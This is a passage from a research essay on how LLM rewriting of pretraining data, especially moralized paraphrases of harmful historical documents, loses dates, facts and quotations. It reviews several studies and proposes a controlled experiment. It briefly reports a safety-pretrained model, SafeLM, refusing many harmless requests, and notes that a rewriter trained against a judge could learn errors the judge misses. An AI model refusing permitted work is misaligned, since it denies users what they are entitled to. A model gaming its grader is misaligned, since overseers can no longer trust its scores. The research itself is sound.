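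Yu and Xiong trained both rewriters from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning. Each rewriter produces several versions of a page, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring versions more likely. The score combines writing quality, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to the model in training. They tested three versions of each rewriter on 1,000 web documents not used in this training.

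| Rewriter | Faithful question-and-answer output | Average similarity of paraphrase to source (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.8% | 0.68 |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 55.0% | 0.52 |
| SynPro | 96.1% | 0.75 |

The untrained model mostly failed by giving answers that were wrong or unsupported by the page, which happened 57.0% of the time. Training without the faithfulness reward helped with questions and answers but left the paraphrases further from their sources than the untrained model's were. A developer who improves rewrites by judging how well they read could therefore make them less faithful without noticing.

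The untrained model's paraphrases sometimes strayed from the subject of the source. Yu and Xiong sorted 500 texts into eight groups by meaning and checked whether each paraphrase fell in the same group as its source. This was true of 99.2% of paraphrases with SynPro, compared with 42.2% with the untrained model.

The 96.1% figure is probably somewhat too high. It comes from a 1.7-billion-parameter judge model that matched its reference labels 95% of the time, and those labels came from another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The same judge supplied the reward during training, so the rewriter could have learned to make errors that the judge misses.

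Yu and Xiong ran two independent checks. SynPro's paraphrases also scored highest on a different similarity measure, with an average of 0.94. For the questions and answers, they used software that picks out named entities, such as people and places. The entity score was above 80% in 76% of SynPro's samples, compared with 62% for the untrained model. This improvement is much smaller than the jump from 34.8% to 96.1%, but the two results are compatible because an answer can contain the right names and still be wrong.

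Yu and Xiong call the entity score "recall", but they describe extracting names from the rewritten text and comparing them with the original. That sounds more like precision. If so, the score does not measure how many of the original's names the rewriter dropped.

### One fact list, several rewrites

*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), SynPro's predecessor, measures recall more directly. Yu and Xiong identified the key points of 30,000 web pages and counted how many the rewrites supported, omitted or contradicted. Their small rewriter, trained in much the same way as SynPro's, kept 95% of the key points.

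The RePro paper compares RePro with two methods that rely on prompts alone. WRAP prompts a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to paraphrase text in the style of Wikipedia. ReWire prompts Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, to reason about a page and then write an improved version. Both kept fewer key points than RePro, which reduced the share of omissions by up to 92%. But a key point is a main idea, so a rewrite could probably omit a minor date or name without affecting this score.

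Yu and Xiong also print several rewrites of one short page, a list of five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915. One item gives the number of deaths for five nationalities, from 43,000 for the British down to 1,370 for the Indians.

| Rewriter | The five death figures | Notable additions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | All present, as "casualties" | None |
| RePro | All present, as "casualties" | "initial advances" by the Allies |
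| WRAP | All present, as deaths | The campaign as a symbol of bravery |
| ReWire | All present, as deaths | Franz Ferdinand's assassination, named battles, Churchill's resignation |
| Trained without faithfulness rewards | All present, as deaths | A start date of May 19, 1915 |
| Trained with a different quality score | None present | Loss of life "on both sides" |

Military casualties normally include the wounded, so calling the deaths "casualties" makes the totals far too low. An automatic search for the five numbers would find them all and miss the error. In another version, the model wrote out its reasoning first and listed the deaths among the important details, but its paraphrase still has "casualties", now with "approximately" in front of the figures. Yu and Xiong describe RePro's version as adhering strictly to the original content, but by the marks used for Duluth, it changed one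 fact and added another.

ReWire's version has close to perfect recall and poor precision. Most of what it adds is true, including a naval bombardment that began on February 19, 1915. But it also puts Mustafa Kemal in charge of the Ottoman forces, when the German general Otto Liman von Sanders commanded them and Kemal led a division. The start date of May 19 is also wrong, since the landings began on April 25. The source gives only the year, so anyone comparing the two would see that the exact date came from somewhere else.

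The version trained with a different quality score is the closest to a moralized paraphrase in one respect, because it describes the source instead of passing on its contents. It mentions "a detailed account of the casualties" but gives none of the figures. It also misdescribes the page, which doesn't list Ottoman losses.

### What similarity scores miss

Checking facts one by one is slow, so researchers often use a similarity score instead. BERTScore, the measure used for SynPro and RePro, represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context. It then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.

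Suppose a rewriter copies a 200-word passage exactly, except that it changes 1920 to 1930. The two years appear in similar contexts, so their similarity might be 0.8, while every other word scores 1. The average would be 199.8/200, or 0.999. A careful paraphrase that kept the year but replaced most of the other words might score 0.75. These scores are invented, but they illustrate how averaging gives the date no more weight than any other word, even though it may be the only word a historian needs.

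Scores that compare whole texts, like the one in HSPD, have a similar weakness, because speeches for and against a policy are on the same topic.

One of SynPro's published rewrites reverses the stance of its source. The source reports that many people treasured the American militia system because it deprived the government of an excuse for keeping a standing army. The rewriter turned this into a question about which system people had "criticized for depriving the government of an excuse", with the militia system as the answer. The rewrite keeps all the important nouns but changes the praise to criticism. The rewriter had already gone through faithfulness training, and Yu and Xiong describe this rewrite and the others printed with it as grounded in the source.

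A rewrite can also remove uncertainty. RePro rewrote a web page on which someone answered a programming question with "i THINK", and the new version explains the answer in confident textbook prose. The page's quality score rose from the 5th percentile to the 98th. This did no harm because the answer is correct, but the same edit would falsify the testimony of a witness who was unsure of a date.

Rewrites can also mishandle quotations. In an essay about exam nerves, the writer imagines anxiety as a monster and tells it to leave for a while. The untrained model in the SynPro study turned this into advice for the student: you "must first excuse yourself temporarily" to take the exam. SynPro's own version stayed much closer to the wording but dropped the closing quotation mark, so the speech runs into the rest of the essay. In a historical document, a missing quotation mark would be enough to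 attribute a defendant's words to the court.

Similarity scores can also be too low for a paraphrase that preserves the facts. A moralized paraphrase that kept every date and quotation but added two paragraphs of commentary would probably score lower than a bare copy with the wrong year. A low score is therefore weak evidence that facts are missing.

Simple software can search a rewrite for every date, number, name and quotation in the source. This would have found the missing year and city in the Duluth example, but not "casualties" or the reversed opinion of the militia. To catch errors like those, a person or a strong model has to compare the statements in the two texts.

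### Rewriting a text again and again

Errors can build up when a model rewrites its own output. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied this by having models translate English passages into another language and back 100 times. The passages were 100 to 200 words long, with 150 each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news from 2024. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which belongs to the same family as the generator in *Safety Pretraining*, and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

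To score the results, the researchers split the English output into atomic facts and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original passage. This method measures precision, so a passage that became vaguer without becoming false would not score lower.

French, German and Dutch did the least damage and Thai the most. The researchers report the rate of factual loss as an average gradient, or slope, of the score:

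| Model, on news articles | Through French | Through Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.004 | −0.018 |
| Mistral | −0.007 | −0.038 |

These gradients can't be losses per round, because the score runs from 0 to 1 and so can't fall by more than 0.01 a round on average over 100 rounds. They are useful for ranking languages and models, but not for estimating how much a single round loses.

The clearest figures come from chains in which Llama and Mistral shared the work and each round passed through both French and Thai. Only 6.3% of the output's facts agreed with the original after ten rounds, and 4% did after 100, so nearly all of the loss occurred in the first ten rounds.

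A news item that Llama repeatedly translated through Thai shows how distortion begins. In the original, a lorry driver pays a fine after slabs fall off his lorry and write off a car worth £50,000. After two rounds, there is one slab, the car has "damage" and its value is "up to £50,000". After ten rounds, a bus has received a fine of $50,000. The early changes are minor, but later rounds can't undo them because they start from the altered text.

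Mohamed and colleagues also tried rephrasing in English, which is closer to what a paraphrasing pipeline does. They asked the models to rephrase 30 news articles 100 times while preserving the full meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the original. Factual accuracy fell more steadily and was still falling at the end. Llama preserved the articles best, and combining it with Mistral and a third model, Gemma, gave the worst results.

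Two precautions helped in the translation experiments, and the researchers tested each on 30 articles. One was to lower the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. With the temperature near zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At 1.0, the highest setting tested, it declined throughout. The other was a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any details.

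This is weak evidence about a single rewrite. In *Safety Pretraining*, a page goes through the generator once, or twice if it becomes a moral education article. Dividing the loss after 100 rounds doesn't give the loss after one or two, because errors build on earlier errors and the rate changes along the way. Many of the translation errors also come from a model's poor command of Thai, which wouldn't affect an English paraphrase. The evidence is more useful for the moral education articles, because a generator working only from the refusal dialogue can't restore anything the dialogue left out.

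### What carries over to moralized paraphrases

None of these studies measured moralized paraphrases, and some of their worst figures come from small models. A rewriter with 1 billion parameters gave unsupported answers more than half the time, but that is weak evidence about one with 8 billion and even weaker evidence about a current leading model. Better models should also make fewer mistakes like the one about Gallipoli's start date. The largest rewriter in these comparisons was Llama 3.3, from 2024, so the figures do not show how faithfully the best models of 2026 would rewrite a page.

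Small generators are still relevant because rewriting a corpus takes so much computing time. Yu and Xiong calculated the time needed to rewrite 72 billion tokens on H100s, processors common in AI data centres. ReWire's large model would need 63,360 hours, WRAP's 2,095, and the smallest version of RePro 727, including its training. The rewrites in *Safety Pretraining* come to more than 100 billion tokens, which helps explain the choice of a small generator.

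Losses caused by the instructions should occur with generators of any size. ReWire's prompt tells the model to act as an expert and not to write less than the original, so the additions are hardly a sign that the model is weak. A stronger model would probably also follow an instruction to remove harmful quotations more thoroughly than a weak one. Maini and colleagues' first prompt produced sanitized output on a 70-billion-parameter model, which supports this.

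The results for RePro and SynPro are poor estimates for moralized rewriting, and probably too favourable. RePro's prompt, which SynPro reuses for its paraphrases, forbids explanations that are not in the source, but a moralized paraphrase has to contain them. Training also rewarded both systems for faithfulness, whereas the generator in *Safety Pretraining* had only a prompt. That generator's precision should be lower because it adds explanations, and its recall is likely to be lower because its prompts ask it to leave things out.

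How much lower is unknown, but it would not be hard to study. The published moral education articles include the URLs of their source pages. Comparing a few hundred articles with their sources fact by fact, and counting dates, names, numbers and quotations separately, would give the first real estimate.

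## What the model learns from rewritten text

The generator dropped Duluth from the postcard example, but a model can still learn the city's name from other pages. To judge the damage, a historian has to trace each fact from the corpus to the model's answer, and has to assess quotations separately because models learn them differently from facts.

A model can learn the same fact from pages that word it differently. "January 20, 1942" and "a Tuesday in January 1942" both support the right answer about when the Wannsee meeting took place, though the first is more precise. But the model learns the exact wording of a quotation only from pages that reproduce it, and every paraphrase trains it on different words. Rewriting can therefore make a model more accurate about dates while making its quotations unreliable.

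### Varied wording makes facts easier to use

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models on web text that NVIDIA had filtered and partly rewritten. The choice drew on an earlier part of the series, which found that models can learn facts far less efficiently when the facts are not reworded.

In that earlier part, from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth dates, universities and employers. Inventing the people let them control how often each fact appeared and how it was worded. Repeating one version of a biography a hundred times could leave a model able to recite the text but unable to answer questions about the person. Models could answer such questions when trained on several versions of each biography that varied the wording and sentence order.

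The likely reason is that when the employer always follows the same four sentences, the model can learn to predict it from those sentences and ignore the person's name. This doesn't help it answer a question that contains the name but not those sentences. When the wording and order vary, the name is the most reliable clue left, so the model learns to link the employer to the name.

This is an argument for paraphrasing historical documents. If a survivor's testimony exists on only one archive page, five faithful paraphrases would probably help a model answer when the witness testified, even if the model could no longer recite the page. But all five would have to keep the date. The pipeline in *Safety Pretraining* also rewrites each page scored 1 to 3 only once, so the testimony would probably get one new wording instead of five. Famous events already appear in varied wording because many people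 have written about them.

A rewrite should also state the fact directly. Allen-Zhu gave models three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked them to complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and the best models, with 8 billion parameters, were right about 50% of the time. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had no instruction training and could not write out their reasoning, so a current chatbot would do much better. Still, replacing "1942" with "the year after the invasion of the Soviet Union" probably makes the date harder for a model to learn, even though a careful reader could work it out.

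### Quotation needs exact copies

The best evidence on wording comes from research on copyright. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated the test every ten characters through the end of the book.

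The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each correct token a 90% chance, its chance of reproducing a 50-token passage is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if this chance was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

Results varied greatly between books. The table gives the share of each book's text that lies in passages a model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing. All three models had trained on both books.

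| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of the Harry Potter book. But it had memorized only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3, so training on a text is not enough for verbatim recall. The model recalls popular books better, probably because other websites copy so much of them.

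It is practically impossible for a model to recall a long passage word for word if it didn't train on the exact words. Cooper and colleagues tested this with books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. In one novel, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, even the likeliest of about 62,000 passages had a roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being reproduced. A model that trained only on paraphrases of a manifesto would be in much the same position. It might still produce a two-word slogan by luck or inference, but the historian couldn't tell from the answer whether it was a guess.

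A model can learn a quotation without training on its source. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it could still reproduce four small parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were all widely quoted online, and included a passage from the King James Bible and some of Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic National Convention. One speech is a small sample, but the same thing should happen with a famous line from any historical speech or document. A model might quote the passage on "natural reduction" from the Wannsee Protocol because books and museum pages quote it. If a pipeline paraphrases those pages too, the model can't learn the original wording from them.

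The tests were easier than a historian's question in one respect. The researchers gave the model the words just before each passage, while someone who asks what a manifesto said about its victims gives it none of the text. Longer prompts often helped. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of the book at a time, and nearly 80% when given 800. However, larger and newer Llama models generally memorized more, so the leading models of 2026 may be able to quote more of what they trained on. If so, they would lose more of that ability if their corpus were paraphrased.

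The evidence so far suggests that rewriting most damages a model's ability to quote famous documents, because few models could quote an obscure testimony even after training on an unaltered corpus. For facts, the risk is greater with obscure documents.

### How a date disappears

Suppose that each rewrite keeps a particular date with probability 0.4. Nobody has measured this rate for moralized paraphrases, so the number is only an example. If the outcomes are independent and *n* documents originally contained the date, then:

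chance that no rewrite keeps it = (1 − 0.4)^*n* = 0.6^*n*

| Documents with the date | No copy left | Exactly one copy left | Average number of copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 36% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 8% | 26% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 4% | 4 |
| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 40 |

Under these assumptions, the date of the Wannsee Conference survives the rewriting because far more than 100 pages give it. The date of a testimony that exists on one archive page is more likely than not to be lost. The same rate of loss per page could therefore leave a model's knowledge of famous events almost intact and remove most of what it might have learned about minor ones. A tester who asked only about famous events would miss this loss.

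Quotations survive less often at every level, because a rewrite that keeps the meaning usually changes the words. If 5% of rewrites kept a given sentence exactly, a sentence quoted in 100 documents would have five exact copies left on average, compared with 40 for the date. Five copies may be too few for a model to recall the sentence word for word, although no study gives a firm minimum.

A model may still fail to learn a fact that appears only once in the rewritten text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves a result about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After pretraining, a model's error rate on these facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies to models that always answer and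 whose probabilities are reasonably well calibrated. A model can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know.

The dates of obscure events are like birthdays in that nothing else in the text implies them. A date that appears in only one document is at risk even without rewriting. Rewriting also puts better-documented dates at risk by removing copies. In the example, a date in two documents has an 84% chance of being left in one or none, and a date in five has a 34% chance.

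The formula also makes assumptions that a real pipeline would break. The most doubtful is that each rewrite keeps or drops a detail independently of the others. The same generator model rewrites every page with a small set of prompts, so it may drop the same kind of detail each time. Suppose it keeps 80% of dates on half of all topics and none on the other half. The average is still 0.4, but a date now has about a 50% chance of disappearing from every rewrite whether five documents contain it or 100, so the date of a famous event is hardly safer than that of an obscure one. Slogans and slurs are the most likely to be lost this way because they are not safe in isolation.

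Other departures from the formula make the date more likely to survive. If the pipeline leaves even one page with the date unchanged, the date stays in the corpus. If it left 20% of pages unchanged, the chance of losing a date that appears in five documents would fall from 8% to under 3%. Developers can also rewrite the same document several times, which gives the date more chances to be kept.

The formula treats a changed date as missing, but a changed date is worse because the model may learn it instead of the correct one. The formula also describes only the corpus, and a date that survives there may still appear too rarely for the model to learn.

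### A small drop in trivia

The closest thing to a recall test in *Safety Pretraining* is TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the models answered closed-book. Scores fell slightly.

| Training data | TriviaQA | MMLU | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 35.2% | 27.4% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 34.6% | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| With rewrites | 33.0% | 28.7% | 43.5% |
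| With refusals and moral education as well | 33.3% | 28.8% | 42.9% |

On this test, the model trained on the version with rewrites scored 2.2 points lower than the one trained on raw text, a loss of about one in sixteen correct answers. Removing the less safe pages lowered the score by 0.6 points, and adding rewrites of some of those pages lowered it by another 1.6, which is odd for a method meant to preserve information. One possible explanation is that, if every model trained on the same number of tokens, the rewrites replaced ordinary web text that probably contained more names and dates.

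Part of the drop could be luck in the choice of questions. The standard error of a score *s* on *N* questions is the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*N*. With 10,000 questions, somewhat fewer than in the usual TriviaQA validation sets, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A 2.2-point drop is more than three standard errors, so it is hard to attribute to the choice of questions, but the 0.6-point drop from deletion is less than one standard error.

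Chance is harder to rule out. Two models trained on identical data can get different scores because their starting weights are random and the order of the data varies. The table gives one score for each mixture, with no repeat runs. A 2.2-point gap on TriviaQA would be about three times the standard deviation of the difference if repeated runs had a standard deviation of half a point, but only about 1.6 times if they had a standard deviation of one point.

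Other studies give a rough idea of this noise. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated some of their training with different random seeds, for 72 runs in all. The standard deviation of the average score on twelve tests was between 0.16 and 0.49 points, and a single test usually varies more. Allen-Zhu reports that seed noise hid the benefit of a design change in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. At 1 trillion tokens or more, the same change raised the average score on thirteen tests by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

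Both models trained with rewrites scored below both models trained without them. Chance alone would produce that ordering one time in six, so this is mild evidence of a real effect. The drop is probably real, but a few repeat runs could easily change that judgment.

The rise in MMLU is even weaker evidence that the rewrites taught more facts. The scores are barely above chance, and a multiple-choice test lets a model recognize a plausible answer it couldn't produce itself. Rewrites in the style of a textbook or a teacher's script might also raise scores on an academic test because the style is similar.

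TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and few of its questions are likely to depend on atrocity records or extremist writing. If 3% of them did, and the model lost half of its correct answers to those questions, the overall score would fall by about half a point, which is less than the standard error of the difference. A severe loss in the subjects that the pipeline rewrites most could therefore go unnoticed.

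An average over several tests can also hide a large difference in recall. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested ways of choosing web pages to train models with about 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers picked pages that resembled the questions in a particular test. On TriviaQA, which tests closed-book recall, the model trained on pages resembling that test scored 48.8%, almost double the 25.3% scored by the model trained on pages resembling ARC-Challenge, a science test. Their averages over ten tests were nearly the same, at 58.7% and 58.1%.

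### Rewriting that tries to keep the facts

On the whole, ordinary rewriting doesn't cause a similar drop in recall, though the results are mixed. This suggests that rewriting itself isn't the cause of the drop.

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA made the text that Allen-Zhu later used. A model with 12 billion parameters rewrote the worst-written web pages in the style of Wikipedia and turned the best ones into forms such as questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. The researchers asked the model to preserve concrete details such as numbers. They also split long pages into pieces, because the model tended to oversimplify longer passages and leave out detail. A developer making moralized paraphrases could easily split pages the same way.

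They tested the rewrites by training four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each.

| Training data | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality pages in the original | 48.2% | 52.5% |
| Low-quality pages rewritten | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| High-quality pages repeated eight times | 53.4% | 55.8% |
| Four of the eight repetitions replaced by rewrites | 53.6% | 56.7% |

Both averages rose, but the MMLU score fell by about a point when rewrites replaced the low-quality pages. Su and colleagues suggest that rewriting may cause slight drops like this by introducing misinformation. They did not check whether the rewrites were accurate, and their ten tests did not include TriviaQA. The MMLU score did not fall in the comparison that kept some original copies.

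*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports TriviaQA results for this text. A model trained on the full Nemotron-CC collection, about 30% of it synthetic, scored 45.3%, while one trained on a collection of web text without rewrites scored 43.8%. The collections also differ in how their makers extracted text and removed duplicates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, but it does make a large, general loss of recall unlikely. Among versions of the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, the one with original pages and only the synthetic questions and answers did slightly better than the one with every kind of rewrite.

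Niklaus and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Hugging Face, ran the more controlled study and used the results to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens. In their main experiments, a small generator rewrote educational web pages in different formats, and they trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on each format. Each model trained on 21 billion tokens, either all rewrites or half rewrites and half original web text. A model trained only on original text scored 11.6 on TriviaQA.

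| Format of the rewrites | TriviaQA, rewrites only | TriviaQA, half rewrites and half originals |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| Frequently asked questions | 11.1 | 13.5 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.0 | 14.4 |

Three of the four formats scored higher than the original text even without any originals in the mixture, and the fourth scored only half a point lower. This is the best evidence that a model can learn facts from rewritten pages about as well as from the originals. The scores are low because the models are small and were trained briefly.

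Some rewrites did worse, however. A prompt called "Extract Knowledge", which forbids the generator to add or alter details, gave a TriviaQA score of 10.5 even with half the text in its original form. Plain summaries gave 10.8. A model trained on NVIDIA's own synthetic text scored 10.0, compared with 13.8 for DCLM, a strong collection of ordinary web text, though the two started from different pages. So an instruction to keep the facts doesn't guarantee better recall. Gaps of a point or so could be noise.

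Word problems did best without the originals, which is surprising because a page turned into arithmetic must lose many of its facts. The gain may come from practice at answering questions. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing good training data with data that happens to match the format of a test. The same caution applies to the drop in *Safety Pretraining*, which might partly reflect the style of the rewrites rather than a loss of facts.

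High scores don't require accurate rewrites either. On the word problems, SmolLM2 got only 57.3% of its equations right, compared with 78.9% for Qwen 3, and 23% of SmolLM2's outputs contained no numbers. Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites still scored higher on average, so a developer who chose a generator by these scores would have picked the less accurate one. The scores were probably higher because SmolLM2's outputs were more varied. Of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same ten characters.

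Together, these studies make it unlikely that rewording alone caused the drop in TriviaQA scores. If the drop was real, the instructions to simplify and sanitize are a more plausible cause. But no one has compared models trained on faithful and moralized rewrites of the same pages, which would settle the question.

### Mixing rewrites with original text

Adding original text to the rewrites raised the TriviaQA score in all four FinePhrase formats, by 0.2 points for word problems and by 2.4 to 3.5 points for the others. It also raised scores on tests of common sense and everyday language, which the rewrites alone had lowered.

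The exact proportion of rewritten text mattered less. Niklaus and colleagues varied it from 10% to 90% and averaged the results over the four formats and all twelve tests. The average score rose from 15.1 with 10% rewrites to 16.8 with 60%, and was 16.7 with 90%. DCLM scored 13.8.

These results support putting some original text in the corpus, but the experiments didn't test whether a developer should keep the original of each rewritten document. The added text came from the same general collection, but the design didn't pair each rewrite with its source page. Adding good web pages helped even when the rewrites came from poor ones. A model could therefore make the same gains without training on any original document about the Holocaust.

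A mixture with 90% rewrites would also be a bad choice for training a model to quote, even if the model scored well. If an all-original corpus of the same size contained 100 exact copies of a sentence, a random tenth of it would contain about ten. The twelve tests would not detect this difference because none measures whether a model can quote a document from memory.

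## Testing the trained model

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model on moralized paraphrases and then asked it to quote, date or characterize the original documents. *Safety Pretraining* reports attack success, refusals and nine general benchmarks, and Sam and colleagues focused on safety. The experiment is feasible, though, and two papers from 2026 already include parts of it.

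### The nearest experiments

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built MedSafetyWorld, an imaginary pharmacology with 10,000 drugs and 1,500 effects, some of them dangerous. They used templates to turn each link between a drug and an effect into training sentences, then trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on different versions of this text. One version left out every sentence that started from a dangerous effect and named a drug that causes it, because a poisoner could use them to choose a drug. It kept the sentences that went from a drug to its dangerous effect, since a patient might ask about side effects. Another version kept both kinds but rewrote the ones useful to a poisoner with a template that called the effect dangerous, which is a simple form of moralized paraphrase.

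To test safety, the researchers asked the models which drug causes a given dangerous effect, and supplied the start of the answer to make a refusal less likely. An attack succeeded if the model named the right drug, so the score also measures recall. The model trained on the rewrites succeeded 43.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the model trained without them. After further training on harmless questions, the rates were 62.0% and 43.2%. The rewrites therefore seem to have helped the model name some drugs that it would otherwise have missed. Li and colleagues consider this a safety failure, but a historian might want a model to retain such facts. The result is only weak evidence about moralized paraphrases, because the rewrites came from a fixed template that treats every sentence alike, whereas a language model would not, and these models had no documents to quote or date.

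Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on ordinary text, on the same text without its harmful documents, and on the same text with short moral reflections inserted into about a tenth of the documents. In a smaller experiment they replaced the reflections with summaries, which comes close to separating the effect of moralizing from the effect of restating. But the original documents stayed in the training data alongside the reflections or summaries. The researchers tested the models' values, safety and general ability, but not their memory of particular documents.

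MedSafetyWorld shows that safety scores can't replace a test of memory. When Li and colleagues removed every mention of dangerous effects, attack success fell almost to zero, but largely because the model had learned less. Its accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Their own method, which inserts safety labels into the text, cut the two attack success rates to 7.6% and 2.2% and left accuracy at 75.0%.

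A historian also can't tell from general benchmarks whether a model would get a document's date right. Li and colleagues tested SafeLM, the model released with *Safety Pretraining*, on six tests of knowledge and comprehension. It averaged 51.7%, while their ordinary model averaged 47.6%, probably because SafeLM had trained on six times as many tokens. On a test of following instructions, SafeLM scored only 13.1%, compared with the ordinary model's 27.4%, because it refused so many harmless requests. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) likewise reports that safety pretraining produces less useful models than safety training applied afterwards.

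### Five training sets

A direct test would be a matched comparison of models that differ in only one ingredient of their training data. The researcher would take an archive of several hundred harmful documents, prepare it in five ways, and mix each version with the same ordinary web text. All the models would have the same size, number of training tokens and post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to answer users).

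| Training set | What it contains from the archive |
|---|---|
| Originals | The unaltered documents |
| Harmful texts removed | Nothing |
| Neutral paraphrases | Reworded documents without judgments or warnings |
| Moralized paraphrases | Reworded documents with judgments and warnings |
| Moralized paraphrases plus originals | Both kinds of text |

Each comparison between two of these models answers a different question.

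| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Originals and harmful texts removed | How much a model learns from the archive at all |
| Originals and neutral paraphrases | The effect of rewording |
| Neutral and moralized paraphrases | The effect of moralizing |
| Moralized paraphrases and harmful texts removed | What the lessons preserve that deletion would lose |
| Moralized paraphrases with and without originals | How much the originals restore |

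The comparison between neutral and moralized paraphrases matters most, because without it a researcher could blame moralizing for errors that any rewriting would cause. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found such errors when language models rewrote medical cases told in patients' own voices, with no moral lesson involved. 34% of the rewrites gave an age that the patient's account had not stated, and half of the invented ages were off by eight years or more. The rewrites kept only 81% to 84% of the facts. The share with invented details ranged from 5% for one model to 39% for another.

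The same generator model should write the moralized and neutral paraphrases, in the same formats and for the same readers. The prompts in *Safety Pretraining* combine moral explanation with children's formats. If the neutral paraphrases were encyclopaedia articles for adults, a difference in results could come from the reading level instead of the moralizing. The best neutral prompt is probably the moralizing prompt with its instructions about harm deleted. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gives a reason to keep the generator the same. Its experiment separately varied which model wrote a response and which model rewrote the reasoning, and both choices affected the strength of the trained behaviour.

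The amount of text also needs controlling. Moral commentary makes a paraphrase longer, and adding the originals could double the number of texts about each document. One solution is to use ten texts per document in every set that includes the archive, with five lessons and five originals in the combined set. Ordinary web text would make up any difference in length. The set of originals would then contain ten identical copies of each document. Since varied wording helps models learn facts, the model trained on neutral paraphrases might do better at dating than the one trained on originals, though it should do much worse at quoting.

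Before training, the researcher should measure each paraphrase's fact recall and note which dates, names and quotations survived. If a model later gets a date wrong, these notes show whether the generator dropped the date or the model failed to learn it. It also helps to put a harmless archive, such as a parish's accounts, into all five sets unaltered. The models should do about equally well on this archive, so a large gap would suggest that chance differences between training runs are affecting the results.

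### An archive that no model has seen

The Wannsee Protocol is a poor choice for this test because the generator model has almost certainly trained on it. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, 12% of the values the models invented matched the original exam question behind the patient's account, so the models had apparently recalled some of the questions. A generator paraphrasing a famous document could likewise restore a date from memory, and the researcher would overestimate how much the paraphrase preserved.

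With an invented archive, the researcher can assign dates at random, so that nothing else in the text implies them, and can decide whether each date appears in one document or ten. Varying the number of mentions would directly test whether obscure facts disappear first. The documents should also differ in stance. If they are all hateful, a model can describe each one's stance correctly without having learned anything about that document, so the archive needs some protests, petitions and dull circulars.

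Inventing an archive means writing new propaganda, which the researcher may not want to publish. If a language model writes it, the prose may also be easier for another model to paraphrase than a real clerk's. A second test on newly digitized records would show whether the results hold for real documents. A model will be able to guess some of their dates from known history, and testing the model trained without the archive would show how often.

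A pilot run should check that a model can learn the facts from the originals. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding training documents about a fact generally helped models learn it and removing them generally hindered learning, but neither worked every time. If the model trained on originals dates only 5% of the documents correctly, the test has almost no room to detect a loss.

### Scoring quotations

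A quotation needs at least two scores. Edit distance counts the words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's quotation into the original. Attribution records whether the model named the right speaker.

A third measure, the QUIP score (short for Quoted Information Precision), finds copied text without a reference answer. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, define it by cutting the model's text into overlapping runs of 25 characters, or about five words each:

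QUIP = runs that appear in a trusted corpus ÷ all runs in the text

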